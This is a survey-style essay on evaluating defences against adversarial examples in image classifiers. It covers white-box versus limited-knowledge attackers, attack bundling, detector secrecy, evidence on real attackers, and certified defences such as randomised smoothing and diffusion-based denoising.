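The main argument is that the burden of proof falls on the defender. A claim of robustness covers every input within the perturbation budget, so a single successful attack refutes it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. In the conference talk on the 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues said that the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". Tramèr and colleagues add what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and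 is still not robust. Withstanding a list of known attacks may therefore show only that the defence stops those attacks.

The first half of the argument, that one success refutes a claim, needs qualifying. A single adversarial image refutes a claim of perfect robustness, but most papers claim a percentage. To refute a claim of 46%, an attack has to succeed on more than 54% of the test images. The attacker also has to attack the right model. The 2018 result on stochastic activation pruning was wrong because Carlini's copy of the defence left out a step. There were many opportunities for such mistakes, since rebuilding the ICLR defences took five times as long as evaluating them, according to Carlini and colleagues.

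Only a mathematical proof can establish that a defence is robust, since failed attacks never do. But Carlini and colleagues point out that the usual proofs cover a specific set of images and guarantee nothing about the next image the model will see. They also note that the best unproven defences often have far higher estimated robustness than anyone can certify.

Without a proof, a failed attack is still evidence of robustness, but its weight depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defence was vulnerable. Sometimes that likelihood is low simply because the attack was implemented badly. DEEPSEC, a software platform that Ling and colleagues presented in 2019, reimplemented many attacks and defences to compare them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found a significant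 flaw in each. DEEPSEC's version of FGSM, the single-step attack, fooled an MNIST model on 30.4% of images. Carlini's version fooled the same model on 66%, so more than half of the apparent failures were due to DEEPSEC's implementation.

At other times the likelihood is high. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. They cut the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37% and then stopped, confident that it would not fall much further. The design was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking. An unlimited attack that maximised a detector's score produced recognisable pictures of that detector's class, as one would expect if the gradients were sound. Doubling the number of PGD steps and restarting from ten random points lowered the accuracy by only one more point. They accepted that their estimate could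 not be final without a certificate, but treated 37% as roughly right. So even the strongest proponents of this argument accept failed attacks as some evidence of robustness, provided that the attacks were good.

### Measured risk and true risk

Uesato and colleagues gave the difference between a robust model and a weak attack a formal definition. Let $m_\theta$ be a model with weights $\theta$, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true adversarial risk, $R(\theta)$, is then 1 minus the robust accuracy. The measured risk is the average loss on the images that one particular attack $a$ produces:

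$$\hat R(\theta,a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(a(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\text{obscurity}(\theta,a)=R(\theta)-\hat R(\theta,a)\ \ge\ 0.$$

A defence's obscurity to an attack is its true adversarial risk, $R$, minus the risk measured with that attack, $\hat R$. Papers report the accuracy $1-\hat R$. Obscurity cannot be negative, because no attack can do more damage than the worst allowed image. The true risk cannot be measured directly, but a stronger attack raises the measured risk, and the increase is a lower bound on the defence's obscurity to the weaker attack.

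To find such minimums, Uesato and colleagues needed attacks that work without useful gradients. One was an older optimisation method called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). At each step, it draws a random pattern of increases and decreases across all the pixels, runs the model on the image with a little of the pattern added and again with it subtracted, and compares the two losses. The average of these comparisons over many patterns estimates which way the loss rises. SPSA only runs the defence forwards, so a step with no derivative does not block it.

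They used SPSA against PixelDefend and JPEG compression, EOT against random resizing and padding, and PGD run through the whole system against a denoising network. The budgets below are in brightness levels out of 256. The weaker attacks resemble the ones the defences' designers had used.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
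| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | about 10% | about 65 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | 15 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | about 1% | about 35 |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | 75 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 47% | about 0 |

The PixelDefend figures come from a faster variant of the defence, and Uesato and colleagues warn that exact values may differ for the original. Against adversarial training, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They call that result "far from conclusive", but it is some evidence of robustness, because SPSA had just found adversarial examples that other attacks missed.

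The definition also lets an evaluator ask, before running any attack, whether the planned test would find adversarial examples if the model had them. Uesato and colleagues suspected from the designs alone that the answer would be no for the first four defences and yes for adversarial training. The results matched their suspicions in all five cases.

### Counting the best attack on each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks can narrow the gap further, but only by combining the results image by image. Suppose that two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, and that 10 of these are the same. Each attack alone reports 60% accuracy. Together they break 40 + 40 − 10 = 70 images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 30%, and a third attack might lower it again. If $s(a,x)$ is 1 when the model still answers correctly after attack $a$ on image $x$, and 0 otherwise, the general rule for $N$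 images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\, s(a,x)\ \le\ \min_{a}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} s(a,x).$$

The left side takes the best attack for each image and then averages, giving 30% in the example. The right side averages first and then takes the best single attack, giving 60%.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gave the name attack bundling to the method of choosing the strongest attack for each image, and added it to CleverHans, a widely used software library of attacks. In Goodfellow's hypothetical example, each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 images, so accuracy is 99% against the best single attack but zero when the strongest attack is chosen for each image. Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the best single attack usually gives a figure close to the per-image one, so the method is more often an easy precaution than a large correction.

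Averaging over attacks is much worse than either method. Goodfellow gives a made-up defence with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The average is about 38%, but any attacker who tries all three will use the last. DEEPSEC ranked defences by such averages and even averaged across distance measures. No real attacker would choose attacks at random, but Carlini explained that DEEPSEC's score of 60% for a defence means that an attacker who picks a random distance measure, then a random attack designed for it, fails 60% of the time.

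Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks on an image and see which one works. Goodfellow lists cases where that may be false. An attacker who cannot query the model has no way to compare attempts, one who must act quickly may have time for only one attempt, and a service may ban accounts that appear to be experimenting, although an attacker with a copy of the model can avoid the ban by experimenting on the copy. Randomised defences bring a different problem, since an attempt that works once may fail when repeated. If a model gave a wrong answer on 5% of runs by chance, an evaluator who made twenty attempts and kept the best would appear to break 64% of images without having found a real weakness. Goodfellow's remedy is to average each attempt over several runs before choosing. Athalye and colleagues had guarded against the same error by requiring ten wrong answers out of ten.

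### An attacker who knows the defence

The strongest attack depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, under which a designer should assume the attacker knows everything about how a system works. An encryption method may rely on a secret key, but it has to be safe even if the attacker can read its algorithm.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep a secret from the attacker under two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to work it out. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

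The principle does not by itself require the defender to reveal the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries, so the weights can stay secret. But weights make a poor secret, because retraining a large network takes far longer than generating a new key, and an attacker can get around secret weights by using queries to train a substitute model.

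The premise could fail for a defence with a secret that is easy to change and hard to extract. Guo and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that their image transformations might be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the quilting process. The 2018 attack assumed the attacker had that information, so it does not show how well the transformations work against an attacker without it. Carlini and colleagues also accept that a test should depend on its purpose. A test of a spam filter whose model outsiders cannot reach should look very different from a test of the worst case for a self-driving car.

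### The two defences at CVPR 2018

Some designers assumed little about the attacker, as became clear when the 2018 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) accepted papers on two defences described as secure against white-box attacks.

Pixel deflection replaces some randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones, mostly away from the main object, and then smooths the image. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) defined a white-box attacker as one who can see the classifier's weights. They deliberately made the defence non-differentiable because attackers can easily differentiate through a differentiable one. Under six standard attacks with small changes, the defended classifier still classified correctly between 81.5% and 98.0% of the images it had originally got right. Their comparison with other defences included only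 attacks that did not take any defence into account.

The other defence was the denoising network in the table above. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained it to clean each image so that the classifier's internal responses would match those for the unaltered original. They reported 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet under "white-box" attacks with a budget of 4 brightness levels. They acknowledge in a footnote that these should be called oblivious attacks, because the attacker targeted the classifier without knowing about the denoiser.

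In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked both defences, the denoiser and Pixel Deflection, using knowledge of how each worked and a budget of $\varepsilon = 4/255$. They ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which cut accuracy to 0% and produced their chosen wrong class every time. Pixel Deflection has a non-differentiable step, so they used BPDA to attack it. Its accuracy also fell to 0%, and the attack produced the chosen class 97% of the time, counting an image as a success only if it did so in nine runs out of ten.

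For Liao and colleagues' defence, this result does not refute the claim in the footnote, because an attack that targets the denoiser falls outside an oblivious threat model. Athalye and Carlini therefore had to argue that the threat model itself was no good, and they gave several reasons:

- Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker in 2017 as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even then.
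- Many earlier defences already withstood oblivious attacks, so another one that does so adds little.
- Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it.
- Even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones as well.

The first reason has good support in the 2017 paper, where six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed against an attacker who ignored them. Carlini and Wagner later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and Carlini and colleagues ask other researchers not to cite the paper to defend the oblivious model. The last reason also has some evidence behind it. Carlini and Wagner attacked the best of the ten detectors without access to its parameters, by training a similar model on different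 data, and 90% of the resulting MNIST examples fooled the original.

Athalye and Carlini offer no data for their claim about serious attackers, which is a judgement about people. Liao and colleagues made the opposite judgement, that white-box attacks are less likely in practice and defences against black-box attacks are therefore more useful. Their denoiser won the 2017 competition against 156 attacks from other teams. Its high scores under oblivious attack measured how well it resisted attackers who were unaware of it, but an attacker who knew about it could have reduced those scores to zero with a standard method.

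### Ten seconds instead of one

Athalye and colleagues do not count a defence as robust if it only makes adversarial examples slower to find. In their view, a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if both fail on the same share of images. They also think it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. Carlini and colleagues say that few reasonable threat models include an attacker who can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

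This is true of robust accuracy by definition, since the formula has no term for how long a search takes, but whether it is true of security depends on the size of the delay. Cryptography relies on attacks requiring too much computation. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and a long enough key makes the search infeasible. A defence that increased the computation needed for an attack in the same way would be worth having even if adversarial examples still existed.

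The defences in these papers fell far short of that. Xie and colleagues' 12,528 random patterns, for instance, did not stop EOT. Carlini and colleagues warn that even a very large number of random settings does not necessarily make an attack much harder.

A slow defence also makes its own evaluation less reliable. SPSA was slow to run against PixelDefend because each of the attack's many queries required the defence to clean an image. Uesato and colleagues treat this slowness as a kind of obscurity, since a longer search might have found more adversarial examples.

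The argument is weakest when attackers can only query a model on someone else's system. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image. If the owner charges for each query, limits how fast queries can be sent or closes suspicious accounts, needing ten times as many queries may make an attacker give up. An attacker with a copy of the model faces none of these obstacles and can keep searching.

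## The case against assuming an all-knowing attacker

Some researchers object that white-box tests measure a defence against an attacker that few real systems will ever face. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis made the most detailed case for this in their 2019 review of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*. They were answering Carlini and Wagner, who wrote in 2017 that anyone proposing a detector must show that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it. Miller and Kesidis had a stake in the question because they had designed a detector themselves.

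### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

Under robust accuracy, a defence counts as successful only if the model classifies the altered image correctly. Miller and colleagues argue that detecting the attack is often more useful. A self-driving car that detects tampering with its camera images can pull over and wait for instructions, and a hospital can repeat a scan instead of diagnosing from an altered one. They add that when attackers supply their own image rather than intercepting someone else's, no honest person is waiting for the answer, so a correct one has no value.

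That last step is too strong, because a spam filter's owner still needs it to label a spammer's email correctly. But the argument is right that a system that reliably raises an alarm can be safe even if its classifier is easy to fool. Robust accuracy alone would not measure this.

A detector needs its own measure because an attack succeeds only if it both fools the classifier and escapes the detector. The designer also has to report false alarms, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging every image. Miller and colleagues point out that Carlini and Wagner's requirement did not mention false alarms.

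### The insider argument

Miller and colleagues accept that an attacker may know the classifier, because the best type of network for a task is often common knowledge and an attacker with suitable data can train a substitute. They think it much less plausible that the attacker also knows a secret detector, including its alarm threshold. They argue that in a security-sensitive setting, that knowledge would have to come from an insider. Organisations have other protections against insiders, such as restricting who knows what and monitoring staff with access, so a test that assumes an insider should include those protections. To test the detector alone, they propose assuming an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector.

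Miller and colleagues' argument is strongest for a custom detector that its owner never describes publicly, and weaker for detectors published in research papers, which anyone can read. They say attackers can't easily guess which detector a system uses because there are many and none is standard. But if one detector proved clearly better, many systems would adopt it and attackers would guess it first, just as Miller and colleagues expect them to guess the classifier.

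Their proposed test also omits a likely kind of attacker, one who suspects there is a detector but does not know which. In their experiments, the attacker without knowledge of the detector does not try to avoid one. This is the oblivious attack that Carlini and Wagner had used as a minimum test.

Miller and colleagues also suspect that nobody can meet the white-box standard, because the attacker moves second and knows everything, while the defender has to prepare for every possible attack without knowing anything about the attacker. This is a good objection to a pass-or-fail rule under which any successful evasion disqualifies a detector, but it has less force against a white-box test that reports a percentage. The 2018 tests clearly separated adversarial training from weaker defences, even though no defence was perfect.

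They add that even an insider cannot know which defence the system will use if it picks one of several at random for each image. But in 2018 researchers had already defeated one randomised defence, which resized and padded images at random, by averaging over the possible random choices. Athalye and colleagues also note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

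### Why a larger change can do worse

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) presented the detector behind these arguments in *When Not to Classify*. They model the activations that clean images of each class produce in several layers of the network. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it "dog", its activations should look unusual for a dog and too much like those of a cat. The detector measures this mismatch and flags the image if the mismatch exceeds a threshold.

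One might expect an attacker to succeed more often by making larger changes. With a detector in place, that need not be true. Let $s$ be the size of the change, $F(s)$ the share of attempts that fool the classifier, and $E(s)$ the share of those that escape detection. The attacker's overall success rate is

$$\text{success}(s) = F(s)\times E(s).$$

As the size of the change $s$ grows, the fooling rate $F$ rises because more images cross into another class, and the evasion rate $E$ falls because the images look less like normal members of any class. Suppose a small change fools the classifier 20% of the time and escapes detection in 60% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 12%. If the two rates are 70% and 35% for a medium change, and 100% and 10% for a large one, the medium change succeeds most often, at about 25% overall compared with 10% for the large one.

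Miller and colleagues found such a peak on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, at most about 13% of attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The original paper gives 19% for this kind of attack, at a threshold where the detector also flagged 12% of clean images. When the attacker knew both, the figure peaked at about 25%, with an average $\ell_2$ change of about 2.9. They concluded that the detector had made successful white-box attacks harder to produce but had not defeated them.

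The peak protects a system mainly against attackers who do not know where it is. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. An attacker with a budget of 4 can still make a change of 2.9, so the best possible success rate within a budget cannot fall as the budget grows. An attacker who knows the detector can search for the most effective size of change for each image.

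### How good was the white-box attack?

The 25% figure is only as reliable as the attack that produced it, and that attack was probably weak. Miller and colleagues used an objective function that combined the size of the change, the classifier's output and the detector's score. They went through the image one pixel and one colour channel at a time, shifted each value by 0.05, and kept the shift if the objective fell. The search stopped when two full passes brought almost no improvement. It used no gradients and could get stuck where no single shift helped but many shifts together would have.

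One sign of this is that, at an average change of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled even the classifier, although Carlini and Wagner's gradient attacks fool ordinary networks almost every time. The threshold also made attacks easier to detect, since it was strict enough to flag 14% of clean images. A fully informed attacker's true success rate could therefore be well above 25%.

Members of the same group later tested a newer detector with a stronger attack. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to judge whether an image looks like a real member of the class the classifier chose. Because this detector is a neural network, an attacker who knows it can compute gradients through both the detector and the classifier. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with 14% false alarms, an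 attacker who did not know the detector almost never beat the whole system, while one who did know it succeeded on every image when the size of the change was unlimited.

An attack without limits can easily succeed, and Wang and colleagues also found that fooling both the classifier and the detector took larger changes and more steps than fooling the classifier alone, so the detector did add some protection. But when changes were large, nearly all of that protection depended on the attacker not knowing about the detector. For the older detector, the gap between 13% and 25% may understate the value of secrecy because the informed attack was so limited.

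### The attacker's effort

The review also compares computing times. Carlini and Wagner's attack took an average of 0.72 seconds to produce a misclassified CIFAR-10 image, more than 600 times as long as the 0.00114 seconds the detector took to check one. The 0.72 seconds covers only fooling the classifier, and the white-box attack on both the classifier and the detector took longer.

This ratio matters less than it seems to, because a defender has to check every image that arrives, while an attacker may need only one that works. At 0.72 seconds per attempt and a 13% success rate, an attacker who does not know the detector needs about 5.5 seconds of computing for each success, which is too little to deter an attacker.

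The failed attempts may be a bigger problem for the attacker than the computing, because many of them set off the detector. How much this helps depends on what the defender can do about an alarm. If the detector flags 14% of clean images and one image in a thousand is an attack, then even a detector that caught every attack would raise about 140 false alarms for each real one, and the defender could not block everyone who triggered it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that detection may be impractical where false alarms are too frequent.

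### Can a detector stay secret?

An attacker can learn about a classifier by sending it images and reading the answers. Miller and colleagues argue that an attacker may be unable to learn about a detector this way if the system does not answer "don't know" when it detects an attack. If it did, the attacker could keep adjusting an image until that answer stopped appearing.

The claimed benefits of detection depend on the system reacting to an alarm. Anyone watching the road can see a car pull over, and a person who is denied access will notice. An attacker who can observe these reactions can use them to test whether an image triggers the detector. A detector is easier to hide if it only warns staff privately, or if the response comes late and could have other causes. Some systems can therefore keep a detector secret, but doing so rules out some of the most useful responses.

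Miller and colleagues also say that nobody has shown that an attacker can use a substitute detector to evade the real one. Carlini and Wagner had come close in 2017 with an attack that used their own copy of a detector. They knew the detector's type, so their result does not cover an attacker who lacks that knowledge, but it does show that keeping the parameters secret may not be enough.

Transfer between classifiers is better documented. Miller and colleagues trained a smaller substitute for a network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Over 80% of the attacks built on the substitute made the real network err, and 56% produced the specific wrong class the attacker wanted. Causing a specific error is therefore harder, but still feasible.

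Their best evidence for secrecy comes from detecting the queries an attacker needs to build such a substitute. They let an attacker query a CIFAR-10 classifier in rounds that grew from 280 images to 4,480, and ran their detector on batches of these queries. In the later rounds, but before the substitute was good enough for a strong attack, the detector ranked attack batches above normal ones more than 97% of the time when the batches were large enough. A service that watches for unusual queries could therefore stop some attackers early, but not one who trains the substitute on other data and sends no queries until the attack itself.

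The attacker may also not know the correct label. Someone who intercepts images automatically may not know what they show, so forcing the classifier to change its answer could turn a wrong answer into a right one. This objection is valid, but it matters little when the classifier is accurate. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments got about 10.5% of images wrong. If the attacker changed each answer to one of the other nine classes at random, only about 1.2% of all images would go from wrong to right.

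### What the designers of the 2018 defences objected

Guo and colleagues suggested that image quilting might hold up better if its exact process were secret. Athalye and colleagues did not test that case, so the question remains open. An attacker without the real image patches would have to build an imitation from other images and hope that the resulting attacks transferred to the real defense. A defender could probably replace the patches more easily than a network's weights, so the patches are at least a reasonable secret to rely on.

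Ma and colleagues object that they never meant their local intrinsic dimensionality detector as a defence. This is a fair complaint about the headline count, which would be six of eight without the detector. It does not support the case against white-box testing, however, because the attack that beat the detector was oblivious, meaning that it did not take the detector into account.

### What real attackers do

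Gilmer and colleagues argued that papers on defences mostly study "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can evade a copyright filter by cropping the picture or adding a wide border, since the viewers won't mind. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing anything about machine learning.

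These examples show that the standard attacker is too weak in one way. That is a reason to distrust a high score on the standard test, but a low score still counts against a defence.

In a white-box test, the designer fixes the defence first and the attacker responds. A defender can be better placed if the attacker has to act first, using a method that does not depend on the defender's model. That method will keep producing the same kind of input, so the defender can collect examples and train a detector to recognise them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that some detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke might still be useful here. Companies also use malware detectors they know to be imperfect, for example to catch familiar malware from unsophisticated attackers or to route samples to the right expert. The defender's advantage lasts only until the attacker changes methods, so the defender has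 to keep updating the detector, as with spam filters.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of how attackers behave. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that people had used for decades.

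Real systems also give attackers less information than a bare model does. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which do not use machine learning, and the early layers block attacks that rely on many queries. The detector's response depends on several layers and is delayed, so attackers may not know which action triggered it, or even that a model was involved.

The phishing data includes only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial attack can make a model confidently wrong, and a page that did so would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

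Attackers who avoid gradients may still take the defence into account. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 but submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Because these teams knew about the detector and worked against it, they were black-box attackers rather than oblivious ones. The contest also shows that query counts miss much of the effort behind an attack, because a person may spend a long time planning each query. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

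More recent work continues the argument without settling it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that look for intrusions in network traffic, where outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or readily query it, and simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. The paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known attacker has used gradients to evade such a system, so it is not independent evidence for that claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) takes the objection into account by describing a gradient-free version of its attack, in which the attacker tries random changes and keeps the best.

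A white-box attacker knows everything about the model but can still use methods that don't require that knowledge. A thorough white-box test should therefore include random changes, transferred examples and old tricks, as long as they stay within the permitted kind of change. Evaluators use gradients because they find errors efficiently, whether or not criminals would find the same errors that way. The habits of real attackers are therefore a poor reason to trust a defence's untested claims, and a better reason to test larger and more varied changes.

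Assumptions about the attacker also matter because defences can make a model less accurate. In Miller and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about 10 points, and the best recent robust models still lose some accuracy. This affects honest users even if nobody attacks. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but misses ordinary signs more often. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. A company could reasonably choose such a defence on grounds of cost, as long as it doesn't claim that the defence would stop someone who knows how it works.

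## The case that broken defences still teach something

A successful attack refutes a defence's robustness claim, but the idea behind the defence may still be worth keeping. Someone may find a version that is provably robust. Knowing why the defence failed may help others design and test new ones. A defence that fails alone may also be useful as one part of a larger system.

Some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 added randomness or cleaned up images. Later defences used both ideas and came with proofs of robustness. Attempts to learn from failed defences and to combine weak ones have had more mixed results.

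### Random noise with a proof

Random resizing and padding relied on the attacker not knowing the next random draw, and EOT defeated it by raising the average loss over many draws. Randomised smoothing makes the average itself the defence. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If $f$ is the ordinary classifier and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, the smoothed classifier is

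$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Liu and colleagues, and separately Cao and Gong, had proposed similar defences without any guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues then proved that smoothing protects against small $\ell_2$ changes, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit of that protection. Suppose $f$ puts noisy copies of an image in the top class with probability $p_A$ and in the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an $\ell_2$ distance of

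$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\times 2.56\approx 0.64$.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud. Among all classifiers that put 90% of the original cloud in class A, the one most vulnerable to a given shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to that shift, 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. After a shift of length $d$, this classifier puts a share $\Phi(1.28-d/\sigma)$ of the cloud in class A. With $\sigma=0.5$, that share falls to one half when $d=1.28\times0.5=0.64$. Every other classifier that started at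 90% keeps at least as large a share.

This argument depends only on how often the network gives each answer. The guarantee therefore holds even if the network's gradients are useless, whatever the attacker knows, and against attacks not yet invented. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. On ImageNet they certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, meaning that the classifier was right and provably would not change its answer within that distance.

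The proof has several drawbacks. Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was wrong. An ordinary prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close to give an answer for 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied. Noise also reduces clean accuracy, which was 67% for the classifier certified at 0.5 and 44% for the one certified at 3.0.

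The certified distances are also small by the standards of the 2018 tests. They are $\ell_2$ distances, not the per-pixel ones that Athalye and colleagues used. An attacker who spreads an $\ell_2$ change of 0.5 evenly over an ImageNet picture's 150,528 values can change each value by only a third of a brightness level. On CIFAR-10 the figure is 2.3 levels, compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of eight. Gaussian noise certifies only round $\ell_2$ regions, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to cover other shapes with other kinds of noise.

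### Cleaning images with a proof

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so its votes scatter and the certified radius shrinks. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training their network on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a second network trained to remove noise, in front of it. At a radius of 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of a standard ImageNet network from 4% to 33%. Training the whole network on noisy images did better, at about 50%, but a denoiser avoids the need to retrain the classifier. The method also works without access to the classifier's weights, with a certified accuracy of 31%. Salman and colleagues used it to defend four companies' commercial image-recognition services.

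Denoised smoothing looks much like the image-cleaning defences that had failed two years earlier, and Salman and colleagues discuss those failures. PixelDefend and Liao and colleagues' denoiser had to remove changes chosen by an attacker, who could search for changes they would miss, but the denoiser in denoised smoothing only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it does this badly, the votes agree less and the certified radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

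Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps, so they are already trained to denoise. At step $t$ of its training process, such a model sees $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise. The defender only has to pick the step at which the noise level matches:

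$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

They ran the denoiser once instead of through all its remaining steps. This was faster and more accurate, probably because each further step adds a little new noise and loses information about the original. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain may come from their models having been trained on more images than the others. At a radius of 3.0, they certified only 13%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

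*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, which produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. The method searches for the noise that causes the worst errors after denoising and trains the classifier on the resulting images. This amounts to adversarial training against the noise that the defender adds.

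The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at three $\ell_2$ radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. The classifiers behind the rows differ.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, trained on noise | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Salman and colleagues, custom denoiser | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion model | 71% (83%) | 54% (77%) | 13% (60%) |
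| Hedayatnia and colleagues, diffusion model and retrained classifier | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 29% (68%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 ImageNet images. In their tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images scored 68% at a radius of 0.5, so the improvement is six images. Hedayatnia and colleagues also found an improvement on 500 CIFAR-10 images, from 57% to 62.8% at the same radius.

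### Cleaning images without a proof

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, also adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope that the attacker's changes will disappear along with the noise. It runs the full series of denoising steps and classifies the result, without taking a vote over noisy copies or providing a certificate. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

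To attack DiffPure properly, an evaluator needs gradients through dozens of passes of a large network, and computing these can take more memory than is available. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient using a numerical solver. Designers of other diffusion purifiers used BPDA. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) approximated the defence with fewer denoising steps so they could differentiate through all of them directly. They then ran 200 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 random draws at each step.

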